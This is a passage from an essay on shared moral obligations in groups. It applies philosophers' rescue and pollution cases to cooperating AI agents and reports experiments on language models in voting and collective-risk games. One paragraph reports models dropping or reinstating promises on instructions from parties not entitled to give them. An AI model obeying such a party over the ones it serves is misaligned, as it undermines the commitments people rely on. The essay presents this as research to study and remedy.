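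Another of their cases shows how the two perspectives can conflict. A fire has trapped one child in room A, one in room B and three in room C. One rescuer could save the child in room A alone, the other could save the child in room B alone, and they could save the three only together. Suppose morality gives each rescuer special reason to be the one who saves a child. From her own point of view, the first rescuer may then go to room A, where she is certain to save somebody, but from the group's point of view she should go to room C. Blomberg and Petersson hold that there is no neutral standpoint for settling which answer is final. They read Schwenkenbecher as thinking there is one, since the greater value of the joint rescue gives each person a reason to adopt the group's view.

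The conflict is less frequent than it may appear. If the first rescuer thinks that her partner will go to room C with probability *q*, she can expect to take part in saving 3*q* children if she goes there, and one child if she goes to room A. Going to room C is therefore also better by this measure when *q* exceeds 1/3. But Blomberg and Petersson give her no guidance when *q* is lower, which is when she needs it.

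### Collins's presumption about the others

Collins wants to explain how Alessandro and Olivier can save the two children without sharing a duty. They are probably a coalition once they can see that they both want as many children as possible to survive. If they are, she says, each should presume that the other will do his part in the best plan, and then do his own. She calls this *coalition-reasoning*. Unlike we-reasoning, which it resembles, it is a way for an individual to decide what to do based on a belief about someone else.

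According to Blomberg and Petersson, Collins starts from even odds and argues that a "ratcheting up" effect leads each member to a strong and justified belief that the others will do their parts. They object that nobody can consistently infer that the odds are uneven from the premise that they are even, which is the same fault they found in the even-odds argument. If Collins is instead describing how people's confidence grows as they think, Blomberg and Petersson doubt that the process is rational. Collins has replied that they too rely on a process that isn't rational, since something merely triggers the change to the group's perspective. They answer that going to the first room is at least rational from the perspective the person ends up with.

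Reasoning alone therefore supplies neither the presumption that Collins's account needs nor the shift of perspective that Blomberg and Petersson's needs. Collins's presumption has two advantages: evidence can support or undermine it, and in this case it only has to justify a probability just above 1/3. But we-reasoning better explains why the first room seems right even before either rescuer has asked how the other will choose.

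The accounts differ more clearly when there is no coalition. Collins says members of a combination, who have no openly shared goal, should use best-reply reasoning. Schwenkenbecher thinks this is wrong about some helpers. After Jane's fall on the trail ride, a passing cyclist stopped and helped two paramedics carry the stretcher up an embankment. He belonged to no coalition when he arrived, yet he seems to have seen what the people there needed to do and worked out his part from that. Collins can say that the cyclist saw an opening and made the best reply to what the paramedics were doing. Either kind of reasoning would have led him to the stretcher, since two professionals were already at work.

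### When a group also needs a plan

We-reasoning resolves the burning building case because only one pattern of action is best. Game theory shows what happens when there are several. A *pattern* is a list of actions, one for each member, and it is *good* if it fulfills the group's obligation. A *group plan* permits each member one or more actions. It is *safe* if the members produce a good pattern whichever permitted actions they choose.

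Now suppose the members know their obligation but have no plan, so each picks any action that is her part of some good pattern. They are certain to fulfill the obligation if and only if every mixture of parts from good patterns is also a good pattern. This theorem holds because members who choose separately may each have a different good pattern in mind, so together they could produce any such mixture.

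If the obligation is to save two children, the burning building case passes this test because there is only one good pattern. It fails the test if each room holds two children. "Both go to the first room" and "both go to the second" are then equally good, but if each rescuer follows a different pattern, they end up in different rooms and save nobody. We-reasoning doesn't favor either pattern, so the rescuers need a plan that both know, such as always starting with the room nearest the street.

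The three storage agents fail it too. Suppose the status page goes down before they have agreed on anything. Each agent can hold its charge as part of a good pattern in which the other two release power, but if all three reason this way, the hospital goes dark. With the stakes assumed earlier, any pair releasing is worth 100 units, and all three releasing is worth 98 because one release is wasted. Three patterns tie for best, so an agent that looks only for the best pattern cannot choose between them. "Everyone release" is slightly worse, but it is a safe plan that each agent can find by itself.

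Agreeing on a plan doesn't remove the need for trust. Blomberg and Petersson point out that if Alessandro and Olivier could only use best-reply reasoning, even an explicit agreement to go to the first room would bind each of them only if he had reason to expect the other to keep it. In practice, an agreement usually gives people that reason.

### Agents that run on the same model

Suppose that two AI agents running on the same model steer rescue robots in place of Alessandro and Olivier. Each might reason that the other will probably reach the same conclusion. If the robots end up in the same room with probability *m*, whichever room an agent chooses, that agent can expect the robots to save 2*m* children if it chooses the first room and *m* if it chooses the second. The first room is better for any *m* above zero, so the agent no longer needs to know which room the other tends to choose.

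Some decision theorists would reject this argument because they think an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and one agent's choice is evidence about the other's but doesn't cause it. They would ask again for the probability that the other agent is going to the first room. A developer can avoid this dispute because the developer's choice does cause what both agents do. If each agent independently goes to the first room with probability *x*, they save 2*x*² + (1 − *x*)² children on average. This average is 2 when *x* is 1, 1 when *x* is 0, and 0.75 when *x* is 1/2, so the developer should set *x* to 1.

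Two agents that share a model may still act differently. They are most likely to act alike if they run on the same version, receive equivalent descriptions of the emergency, have the same instructions about what matters, and face a choice that the model almost always makes the same way. Even identical agents may follow the same rule and end up in different places. If the robots enter from opposite sides and each goes to the nearest room, they will split up and save nobody. The same will happen if they are told to go to "the first room" and each counts from its own entrance. In other emergencies the agents need to do different things, as when one store has to start before another. Identical reasoning is then an obstacle unless something distinguishes the agents.

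Even seemingly minor differences in instructions can matter. One robot's operator may have told it to save as many children as possible, while the other robot's operator told it to avoid failed rescues. If the second robot takes this as a reason to prefer the room with one child, the fact that both run on the same model is poor evidence that they will go to the same room.

### A vote among isolated models

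Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, measured how strongly wording can affect such choices. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine being a living person in a vote between two options, A and B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while anyone who chooses B survives only if at least half of the voters choose B. In each session, a model read one of two descriptions of the vote and had to answer with a single letter, with no memory of other sessions and no contact with other models. They ran each model 20 times on each description, which gave 3,280 responses.

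The first description emphasized that choosing A guarantees one's own survival. The second began with the threat to people who choose B if most choose A, followed by the rule that everyone survives if most choose B. The rules were the same, except that the second description did not cover an exact tie.

On the first description, the models chose B in 4.3% of responses, and on the second in 68.8%. The size of the change differed between families:

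| Family | Models | Chose B, first description | Chose B, second description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71.4% |
| GPT | 18 | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |

Every family moved toward B, although DeepSeek's change was small enough to be due to chance. Some models refused or gave unusable answers. On the second description, no Claude model chose A, and the 28.6% of Claude responses that didn't choose B were refusals or unusable answers.

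Everyone survives if all choose A or if all choose B, so it is questionable whether B is the cooperative choice, as Wang and Zhang describe it. A we-reasoner therefore finds two equally good patterns that, by the theorem, are dangerous to mix. B has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. If the plan is for everyone to choose B, up to half can choose A and nobody dies, whereas if the plan is for everyone to choose A, each person who chooses B dies. But A protects whoever chooses it, whatever the others do.

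If we treat the responses as votes, far more people would have died when voters read different descriptions than when they all read the same one. If all 3,280 voters had read the first description and answered at the observed rate, about 140 would have chosen B and died. If all had read the second, most would have chosen B and everyone would have survived. But if half had read each, as in the actual experiment, 1,198 would have chosen B. That is 36.5%, below the threshold, so all 1,198 would have died.

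The study is good evidence against assuming that similar agents will choose alike when their prompts differ. It is weaker evidence about agents that know they share a model. Wang and Zhang asked each model about a vote among people, so the task didn't require them to consider what their own copies would do. They also pooled the results by model family, and models within a family may behave quite differently. They suggest that isolation makes agents more sensitive to framing, but they didn't test agents that could communicate for comparison.

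The wording may matter less when models deliberate more. In an exploratory comparison, runs without visible reasoning chose B 5.4% of the time on the first description and 81.1% on the second, while runs with visible reasoning chose it 0.3% and 25.4% of the time. The gap between descriptions was about 76 points without visible reasoning and about 25 with it, but different models produced the two sets of runs, which may explain some of the difference.

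Wang and Zhang recommend giving isolated agents explicit shared goals and ways to verify each other's commitments. Developers can also measure how likely the other agent is to choose each room, which Alessandro and Olivier had to guess. Suppose tests on hundreds of descriptions of a fire show that the robots' model chooses the room with two children 95% of the time. An agent that knows this can expect to save 1.9 children by going to that room and 0.05 by going to the other, so best-reply reasoning is now enough. However, the 5% of failures might all come from descriptions that count rooms from the robot's own entrance. If the other robot has received one of those, the average does not predict which room it will choose.

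## Björnsson's lake and lifeboat, and members who will not help

Alessandro and Olivier both want to save as many children as they can, and they need only a way to settle on the same room. Gunnar Björnsson's cases include people who don't want to help. He thinks a group of such people can still have an obligation, because of what morality can require each member to care about. Sean Aas reaches a similar conclusion by asking what each member must be ready to do.

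### The solvent and the air mattresses

In a case from Björnsson's 2014 paper, Alice, Bertha and Claudia live some distance apart around a forest lake. They have just learned that the solvent they use when painting their boats is killing the fish. Getting rid of it safely would be a minor hassle. The fish will survive if at least two of the three stop polluting, but not if only one does. Many people would say that the three have an obligation to save the fish. As with the storage agents, though, what any one of them can achieve depends on the other two. (Each may still have a duty to stop polluting, but that is a different duty.)

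In *Offshore wind*, a higher-stakes case from Björnsson's 2020 chapter, fifteen children are playing on air mattresses close to a beach when the wind turns and begins to carry them out. The only adults there are three parents, each of whom came with one of the children. Each parent could swim out and catch one child if she started now, but any two of them could drag a lifeboat into the water, row out and pick up all fifteen. Each quickly realizes this.

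Björnsson then varies how willing the parents are to help. Those who refuse are closet racists who care about their own children but not about the other twelve, because of those children's skin color.

| Variant | The parents | What the three ought to do | What each ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plenitude** | All three are ready to help save everyone. | Save all fifteen children. | No particular parent has to help, because the other two would launch the boat without her. |
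| **Scarcity** | One is ready to help, and two would refuse. | Save all fifteen children. | Each of the two who would refuse ought to help. The ready one has no obligation to, because nobody will join her. |
| **Helplessness** | All three would refuse. | Save all fifteen children. | None has an obligation to help with the boat. Each may have to make a quick appeal to the others before she swims to her own child. |

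The third column stays the same because the group's abilities don't depend on who is willing. When we ask what one parent can do, we treat the other two parents' unwillingness as part of her circumstances, like the wind. We don't treat anyone's unwillingness this way when we ask what the three can do together, because all their choices are then open. An agent's unwillingness to do something doesn't normally cancel her obligation to do it, and the same seems true of a group.

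Like each parent in Helplessness, a lone parent on the beach can save only one child and ought to help save the rest if her help would make a difference. But nobody would say that she ought to save all fifteen.

The group's obligation can disappear, though. Suppose the boat looks leaky and hard to handle, and a failed attempt would take so long that the parents could no longer reach their own children. The attempt would in fact succeed, but the parents can't know that. Björnsson thinks that each parent may then swim to her own child, and that the three are no longer obligated to save everyone. This is part of his case against Wringe's view that the group's obligation comes first. If the group had duties independently of its members, it is hard to see what could outweigh the chance of saving so many more, since the group has no child of its own.

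In one version of the lake case, each of the three knows that the others refuse to stop polluting, and that if she stopped alone, the sudden but insufficient drop in pollution would kill the fish sooner. Each may then have an obligation *not* to stop, even though the three together still ought to save the fish. Björnsson admits that this sounds nearly paradoxical but thinks it is coherent.

### Whether the others' unwillingness is an excuse

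Each of the three parents in Helplessness can truthfully say that the lifeboat was never an option, because the other two would have refused. So three people who together could easily have saved twelve more children seem to excuse one another.

In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas asks what would excuse a member from doing her part. He begins with a company that has agreed to tow a car. The owner has to provide a truck and a lot, the dispatcher has to take the call, and the driver has to hitch up the car. The members can't each have a duty to do their part whatever happens, since a driver with nowhere to take the car shouldn't hitch it up. But if each must do her part only when the others do theirs, a company in which nobody cares about the job violates no duty. Aas takes this objection from Robert Goodin, who argues that badly motivated people would then excuse one another.

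Lawford-Smith answered that each member must either do her part or reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas thinks this asks for the wrong belief. In his example, only the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula can remove him, by killing him, and no guard can do it alone. They are under surveillance and can't conspire, and anyone who starts an attempt that the others don't join will suffer horribly. Each guard knows that the others are probably as revolted as he is, so he can't reasonably believe that they would refuse to join him, but he can't be confident that they would join him either. It seems too much to ask him to strike first, so reasonable doubt about whether the others would join must be enough to excuse him.

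Doubt is not the whole excuse, however. In a second version, every guard has the same good evidence that his fellows are decent men, but many of them would in fact falter once an attempt began. The guards who would have joined in have done all that morality asked of them, while those who would have faltered have not. Since they all have the same evidence, the difference must lie in their readiness. Aas concludes that a member who doesn't do her part is excused only if

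1. she reasonably doubts that enough others will do theirs, and
2. she is prepared to do hers if she becomes sufficiently sure that they will.

How sure she must be depends on what happens if she acts and nobody joins her. A guard needs to be very sure, but a storage agent that risks only a little charge can act on a small probability that others will join.

Aas argues that the second condition is nearly sufficient on its own. A member who is prepared to act once she is sure of the others will then act if she can, so if she hasn't acted, either she wasn't sure of them or something stopped her. Being prepared doesn't guarantee success, as a soldier may be prepared to fire on command even if his gun then jams.

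Aas follows Goodin in suggesting that readiness may also have to include a disposition to act if the other would act in response. This would end the deadlock between two storage agents that have each offered to release power once the other confirms.

### From readiness to an obligated group

So far this describes what members owe if their group has an obligation. To show that unstructured groups have obligations, Aas turns the reasoning around. He uses Collins's beach, where sunbathers can reach a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain:

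1. Each sunbather ought to be prepared to do her part if enough others will.
2. If they all are, they are likely enough to save the swimmer.
3. When people act on such readiness, the group is trying to save the swimmer.
4. To be able to do something is to be likely to succeed if one tries, so the group is able to save the swimmer.
5. Whatever can act is an agent, so the group is an agent in a minimal sense, and nothing prevents it from having the obligation.

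The argument keeps the agency requirement but makes it very easy to meet. On Aas's final formula, a group has an obligation exactly when the first two steps are true. One can therefore deny the sunbathers' obligation on only three grounds: nobody has to be prepared to go in, perhaps because there are sharks in the water; too few of them can swim; or they couldn't organize a chain even if everyone were willing, perhaps because they share no language.

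Step 3 is the most original and the least secure. Aas imagines sunbathers who run about, talking frantically and looking for a way to reach the swimmer, but don't find one in time. We would say that they tried to save him. But each knew that she couldn't save him alone, so each tried only to *help* save him. That is different from trying to save him, just as someone who encourages a runner to train isn't trying to win the race. So it seems that the group tried to save him. Aas grants that this way of talking might be confused and claims only that his opponents have to show that it is.

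But the sunbathers in this example are already talking to each other. Aas says that they are not yet trying when each has merely formed an intention to help if the others will. His final argument works only if readiness amounts to trying, or at least leads to it. He can connect the two because he counts signaling as part of readiness. If I must be willing to pay for my meal and the restaurant takes only cash, I must be willing to pay in cash. Likewise, if the sunbathers can save the swimmer only by first telling each other that they are willing, each must be willing to do that too. Aas applies this to Lawford-Smith's example of the German army. If a code of honor kept its members from telling the lies they needed to evade the secret police, and they could have given up the code, they may have had to do that first.

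### Björnsson's analysis

Björnsson, who rejects Collins's claim that a group needs a decision procedure to bear duties, doesn't need the group to be an agent even in Aas's minimal sense. His analysis is that a group has a moral obligation to do something if and only if

1. its doing so is morally important, and
2. its doing so would be ensured, in a normal way, if its members cared as can be morally demanded of them.

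In Offshore wind, it is important that the three parents save everyone. If each cared about all fifteen children as morality can demand, two of them would soon launch the boat. So the three have the obligation in all the variants, including the one in which nobody cares about the twelve. Björnsson applies the same formula to individuals, whom he treats as groups of one. He thinks the group's obligation counts as an obligation because the parents stand in the same relation to the rescue as a single person does to whatever she ought to do.

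To *ensure* an outcome is to rule out the relevant alternatives, which doesn't always mean causing it. A lock ensures that nobody enters a room even on a night when nobody tries the door. According to Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations*, appropriate care ensures an action if people who care appropriately perform it in every relevant possibility, and do so because they care in at least some of them. People can therefore fulfill an obligation out of habit or for money, as long as they would have acted out of care without the habit or the money.

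The words "in a normal way" exclude luck. In Björnsson's case *Serendipity*, the adults' only apparent chance of saving the children is a lifeboat on a stand, held in place by a rusted arm. Hitting the arm with an iron rod, which they could do, wouldn't free the boat, but the noise would attract a coast guard vessel anchored out of sight behind a rock, and its crew would rescue the children. If the adults care enough, they will hit the arm, and the children will survive. Yet the adults don't seem to have an obligation to save the children, because they could do so only by accident. They have an obligation to try. If they had known about the vessel and hit the arm to call it, saving the children would have been their obligation.

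Aas has no such condition and requires only that success be likely enough. Björnsson thinks that if even people who cared properly would have only a chance of succeeding, morality demands at most that they try.

Björnsson's rough rule for who belongs to the group is that the obligation falls on those who would be involved in bringing the outcome about if they all cared as they should. If every moral agent in the world cared appropriately, the children on the air mattresses would survive because the three parents would save them. It would still be absurd to say that humanity has an obligation to launch the lifeboat. In the lake case, a fourth neighbor, Debra, has never used the solvent. She could add a chemical that would change how it kills the fish, but she couldn't save any of them, so she doesn't share the obligation.

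Vuko Andrić objects to the first condition of the analysis in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (edited by Campbell and Torpman, 2024). Andrić argues that a group needn't have an obligation to do everything that is morally important, since it may be important that the group save people from starvation but more important that it not do so by fraud. If "morally important" instead means "most important, all things considered", Andrić suspects that it is just another name for "obligatory", which would make the analysis circular. Björnsson can answer that the second condition rules out an obligation to commit the fraud. If fraud really is worse here, people who cared properly about both honesty and hunger would not commit it, so their caring would not ensure that it happened. "Important" can then keep the weaker meaning that Björnsson gives it elsewhere, that it would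 be bad if the group didn't act. The analysis still relies on a moral notion, because it refers to what can be *demanded* of people. Björnsson replies that these demands are about what people are sensitive to, whereas obligations are about what they do.

Björnsson takes another difficulty more seriously. Analyses that ask what a better person would do tend to give bad advice to people who aren't better. For example, a bad-tempered man who has just lost a humiliating game of squash would walk over and shake hands if he cared about his opponent as he should. As he is, he would end up insulting his opponent, so he had better cool down first. Björnsson suggests two repairs. The man's obligation may be to shake hands *politely*, which he can't do in his present mood. Or morality may demand only the kinds of care that are up to the person, and if the man can't calm down on the spot, a proper concern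 for his opponent would include staying away for a few minutes. Both repairs are plausible for the squash player, but the second could reduce the obligations of groups, because it isn't obvious that the parents can drop their racism while the children drift out to sea.

### Members who know that the others will refuse

Björnsson uses two cases to argue against the rival accounts, which base a group's obligation on its members' duties to organize, to we-reason or to be ready.

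In *Visible helplessness*, any parent who thought about saving all the children would see at once that the other two weren't interested, and that any serious attempt to persuade them would put her own child at risk. Björnsson thinks the three still ought to save everyone, since together they can and would if they all wanted to. But no parent is obligated to start organizing, reason about a joint rescue or prepare for one.

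Aas has a good reply to this. He holds that whether people must be willing to do their part does not depend directly on how likely the others are to do theirs, because otherwise they could excuse one another by being unwilling. A mother swimming toward her own child can still be someone who would have gone to the boat if another parent had called her. Being disposed this way takes no time or strength from her swim. If readiness is a disposition of this kind, the case does not show that she has no obligation to have it.

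Björnsson anticipates something like this. Aas says in a footnote that a good enough character may be all that readiness requires, and Björnsson observes that this comes very close to his own view. Elsewhere Aas describes readiness as an intention to act if others do, and he needs something that active to claim that a group of ready people is trying. Three people of good character who have given a rescue no thought are not trying to carry it out. So Aas seems to have to choose between a kind of readiness that survives Visible helplessness and one that supports step 3 of his argument. He could give up the claim about trying and keep only the rest of his formula, that the group would be likely to succeed. But he would then lose his argument that the group is an agent, and with it his way of satisfying the agency requirement.

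Björnsson's own account has some trouble with cases where members know that the others won't help. If each parent has learned over many summers that the other two despise the twelve children, a sudden change of heart in all three might not be enough, because each would still believe that the others didn't care. Björnsson answers that people who cared would usually let it show. He proposes a *pro tanto* obligation much like Collins's duty to signal, which a member can meet by making an offer or a modest first contribution. He accepts that the shared obligation may disappear where even caring members would still believe that the others were unwilling, but he expects this to be uncommon.

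The second case is the ferry that Björnsson also used against Collins. If the passengers care about staying afloat, they won't capsize it, and it would be strange to say that they must organize, reason as a group or even prepare to stop one another. Aas could answer that no collective action is involved. On his view, if a result comes from a pattern of behavior that nobody aims at, we have no reason to say that the group has an obligation in addition to its members' separate ones. Each passenger ought not to join a rush to one side, and if none does, the ferry stays upright. That reply works for the ferry, since its passengers could hardly capsize it by accident.

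The lake case is harder for Aas's view. In one version, Alice, Bertha and Claudia each believe that the fish will die whatever she does, but each separately decides to stop so that she has no part in killing them. The fish survive. Björnsson thinks that the three have fulfilled their obligation to save the fish, although none of them meant to act with the others. Someone might object that they only removed the reason for the obligation. Björnsson replies that most of us fulfill our duties not to steal or kill without ever considering doing either.

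### Blame that no member bears alone

If the three parents refuse and twelve children drown, no parent is individually to blame for the twelve deaths, since the other two would have refused to help her. Björnsson still thinks the three are to blame together. On his account, people are to blame for something if it is morally bad and their failure to care as they should explains it in a normal way. The children drowned because the parents didn't care enough about them, although they would still have drowned if just one of the parents had cared enough.

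In a variant of the case, only one parent is a racist. The other two have convincing but misleading evidence that the boat leaks and that using it would endanger their own children. The twelve drown as before, but on Björnsson's account the trio isn't to blame, because two of its members have a good excuse. We can blame the racist for her attitude and for not asking the others to help, but not for the deaths. Yet she thinks and does exactly what she did when all three were racists. An individualist will say that she is equally guilty in both cases and that we don't need to add a share in a collective guilt. Björnsson answers that blame for a harm requires a fault that helps explain it, not control over it, and that the racist's fault helps explain the deaths only when combined with the others' faults.

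Björnsson's account can also accommodate Schmid's diligent passenger. A harm may occur because there was too little concern in the group as a whole, even if some members had enough. He notes that on this reading, blaming the group doesn't implicate every member. Blomberg and Petersson, also writing in the volume edited by Campbell and Torpman, think it can be fitting for even an innocent member to feel guilt from the group's perspective if she identifies strongly enough with the group.

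### The storage agents under the analysis

Suppose again that the three storage agents are moral agents. Keeping the hospital's power on is important, and if all three cared about the patients, at least two would release power. On Björnsson's analysis, they ought to keep the power on in every variant.

Batteries can fail, so it is unclear when an outcome counts as "ensured." If each store has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, two stores that both try will supply the hospital 81% of the time. If all three try, at least two will work 97.2% of the time. Aas would probably count either figure as likely enough. Björnsson would have to decide whether a failed battery is a relevant possibility. If it is, the agents are obligated only to try.

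Known refusals can also remove a shared obligation. Suppose the status page is down and each agent has a record of the other two ignoring past requests. At the stakes assumed earlier, caring agents would still release power, since even a 3% chance of making the difference is enough. But suppose each store is also the only backup for a clinic, so that the downside of a release is 60 units instead of 2. Each agent would then need a better than 60% chance of making the difference, and given the record, all three might hold back however much they cared. In that case they have no shared obligation to keep the power on. If the page is working, they probably do have one, because agents that cared would post offers and the old record would stop mattering.

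### What caring could mean for an AI agent

Björnsson defines caring about something as being disposed to notice what affects how well it is doing, and to invest resources in promoting it in light of what one notices. This definition doesn't mention feelings such as worry and relief, which are part of caring about someone in the ordinary sense. The agent also doesn't have to think about morality at the time. A man rushing around a corner to catch a train ought not to shove the people in his way, and Björnsson thinks it is enough that his quick, unreflective reactions steer him past them.

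The definition alone covers too much. A thermostat detects a room's temperature and uses energy to keep it steady, but nobody would blame it if the room got cold. Björnsson avoids this problem by adding that moral demands apply only to agents with the necessary capacities, including a general ability to grasp such demands and act on them. These capacities come in degrees, and he allows that the amount of care we can demand may vary with them. An AI agent with a limited understanding of harm might then be subject to limited demands, if any.

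Engineers can test the dispositional reading. They could replace the hospital with a dialysis clinic, reword the alert to avoid words like "emergency", or report that the hospital's own generator has started. An agent that responds to the danger to patients across many such changes, and weighs it against its other responsibilities, comes much closer to caring in Björnsson's sense than one that releases power whenever it reads the word "hospital".

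Feelings matter again when it comes to blame, which Björnsson ties to obligation. Blomberg and Petersson cite John Stuart Mill's view that guilt is unpleasant and works as a basic form of punishment. If that is right, blame would miss its main purpose when directed at an agent that can't feel anything. Björnsson has argued that companies can be moral agents, which suggests that he wouldn't insist on human-like felt concern. But a company, unlike an AI agent, has human members. The dispositional reading therefore seems enough to predict whether a group of AI agents would prevent a harm, but not to establish that they are to blame if they don't.

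Andrić questions whether anyone can have a moral duty to have a disposition, since people can't adopt dispositions at will as they can choose actions. This doubt looks different for AI, because developers can shape their agents' dispositions through what they do. Whatever the agents owe, a duty to make them attentive to danger would be an ordinary duty to act, and it would fall on the developers. If the agents can't care in the relevant sense, Björnsson's rule about membership also points to the people who configured the stores, because their concern would have kept the hospital supplied.

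### Guidance from an obligation that may ask nothing of anyone

"The three of you ought to save the fish" doesn't imply that Alice should do anything when she knows that the others will keep polluting and that stopping alone would only make the fish die sooner. Björnsson says he aims to make sense of shared obligations, and he leaves open how useful it is to focus on them.

They can be useful to a speaker who addresses everyone at once. Each neighbor treats the other two's choices as fixed, but someone who calls all three to a meeting and tells them what they ought to do together may change all their minds. This is close to what Björnsson calls the activist's perspective. Activists think that we can solve a problem together, that we therefore ought to, and that each of us has some obligation to help, at least when the chance of success is high enough.

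The last qualification matters because a shared obligation doesn't become a general instruction to join in. Björnsson imagines that you come upon two people struggling to pull a drowning man out of violent waves. An off-duty lifeguard nearby could almost certainly save him, but hesitates because the man bankrupted the lifeguard's family, and urging the lifeguard on would make him more reluctant. You could join the two rescuers, but you are too weak to improve their chances. Or you could help a second man swim the last few strokes to shore, which he is about to reach by himself. Björnsson thinks you should help the second man, even though he hardly needs it.

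For developers, the shared obligation is most useful as a guide to testing. Suppose an engineer tests storage agent A with two simulated partners that always refuse. A caring agent posts an offer, gets no reply and holds its charge. An indifferent agent also holds its charge, so both pass if the engineer records only whether A released power. Three indifferent agents could each pass this test and then let a real hospital lose power. The engineer can tell the two kinds apart by recording the offers, by giving A one willing partner, or by running three copies together and checking whether the power stays on.

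## A threshold fund and agents that must show they are willing

In the *collective-risk game*, players start with equal amounts of money and pay into a shared fund over several rounds. They keep whatever they have left if the fund reaches its target, but they are all likely to lose it if the fund falls short. Researchers introduced the game to study how groups make decisions about climate change. The game is a threshold case in which each player would keep more if the others paid instead. Researchers can use games like this one to measure how often language-model agents contribute, respond to each other and keep their promises.

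### When one agent's help is decisive

In the hospital case, A's release changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other two stores also releases power. If B and C each do so with independent probability *p*, the chance of this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.18 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. When *p* is 0.1, A would probably waste its charge because too few others are helping. When *p* is 0.9, A would probably waste it because B and C would release enough without it.

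At the stakes assumed earlier, where a release loses 2 units of value and the hospital's supply is worth 100, A should release at almost any value of *p*. Suppose instead that electricity is scarce and a release loses 25 units. A should then release only if 2*p*(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.25, which means *p* is between about 0.15 and 0.85.

If all three agents make the same estimate, they can fail in two ways. They all hold their charge if each gives the others a 10% chance of releasing, which proves roughly right, and also if each gives the others a 90% chance, which proves badly wrong. The hospital loses power in both cases, although each agent would have released its charge if it had known it was needed. A could have learned that it was needed from a signal sent by B or C.

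### What a conditional promise changes

Suppose A can bind itself to release power if exactly one of B and C does. B's release then makes the difference whenever C holds its charge, because A will join B. If C releases with probability *p*, the chance of this is 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.1, B's chance of being decisive rises from 0.18 to 0.9, and B should release as long as *p* is below 0.75. If B also counts the charge A would use, it has even less reason to hold back. When C releases too, A keeps its charge, so the total used is the same as if B had left it to A and C.

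C can reason the same way. B and C then face a volunteer's dilemma, in which one of them is enough but each may leave it to the other. Finding one volunteer is still easier than finding two.

An unconditional promise from A would help B just as much, but A would lose 25 units if nobody joined it. In other situations an unconditional promise achieves nothing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If one player promises to cooperate regardless, the other still does better by defecting, but a promise to cooperate only if the other does makes cooperation worthwhile for both.

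*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) describes a way to keep agents with conditional promises from waiting for each other. Each player submits a rule stating the least it will do, given what the others do. A central mechanism finds the largest combination of actions that fits all the rules and binds everyone to it. If each of the three storage agents submits "release if at least one other does", the rules allow either all three to hold or all three to release. The mechanism chooses the larger combination, so all three must release and one charge is wasted. Changing the condition to "exactly one other" would avoid the waste, but three different pairs would then fit the rules equally well, so the agents would also need an order of priority.

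All this assumes that the promise is credible. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists several things that can make it so: a reputation worth protecting, a legal contract, a smart contract (code that executes automatically when its conditions are met), or a program that an agent submits to act in its place. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that if a commitment works by modifying an agent's weights, the agent's user can escape it by shutting the agent down. A's company could prevent this by giving the grid operator's software control of the release, so switching off A would not cancel the promise.

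A promise can also fail without any dishonesty. *Empty Commitments* (2026) calls a promise empty if the agent's deployment gives the agent no means of keeping it. For example, A might promise to release power at minute eight when its session ends at minute five. A might also drop a promise because the wrong party told it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the recipient had released them. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. The remedy was a rule about who may release a promise and a record of each promise's status, which the agents could keep themselves. The evidence comes from scripted workplace chats, but A would face a similar test if C posted a message such as "B doesn't need you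 any more".

### Five models and a shared fund

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play the collective-risk game. Six players started with 40 units each and paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a fund in each of ten rounds. After every round they saw everyone's payments, but they could not send messages. The target was 120 units, so an equal share was 20 per player, or 2 per round. If the fund fell short, all six lost their savings with a probability that varied between games from 0 to 100%. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each player either keeps 40 units or loses them all, which averages 20 units when the risk is 50%. Reaching the target therefore gives a higher average payoff than paying nothing only if the risk is above 50%.

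Each model first played 110 games against copies of itself, ten at each of eleven risk levels:

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

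The best possible average payoff was 25.5. The success rates are a poor guide to how well the models played. Grok always reached the target, but it kept contributing long after that. GPT-5.6 Luna's failures include the ten games without any risk, in which it sensibly contributed nothing. It succeeded in about 77 of the 100 games with risk. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, but almost all of its copies contributed nothing in the last. Its groups would have succeeded if every player had contributed the same amount in the last round as in the ninth.

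Apart from Grok, the models paid almost the same amount at every risk level above zero. When people played under the same rules in an earlier experiment, half the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Huynh and colleagues note that a player who strongly dislikes risk might pay an equal share even when the risk is low. But a dislike of risk can't explain why four of the five models paid when there was no risk, since those payments protected nobody.

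The prompt may have encouraged them to pay, because it called the fund a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. Replacing such phrases with neutral ones made little difference, but telling each player that only its own final cash mattered cut Claude's and Gemini's payments at zero risk to almost nothing. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna also began to pay more when the risk was higher, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%, while Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 at both. When asked separately which strategy paid more at a given risk, these three models mostly answered correctly, so they seem to have been able to identify the better strategy but not to have used that ability when they played.

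### Whether the agents adjusted to each other

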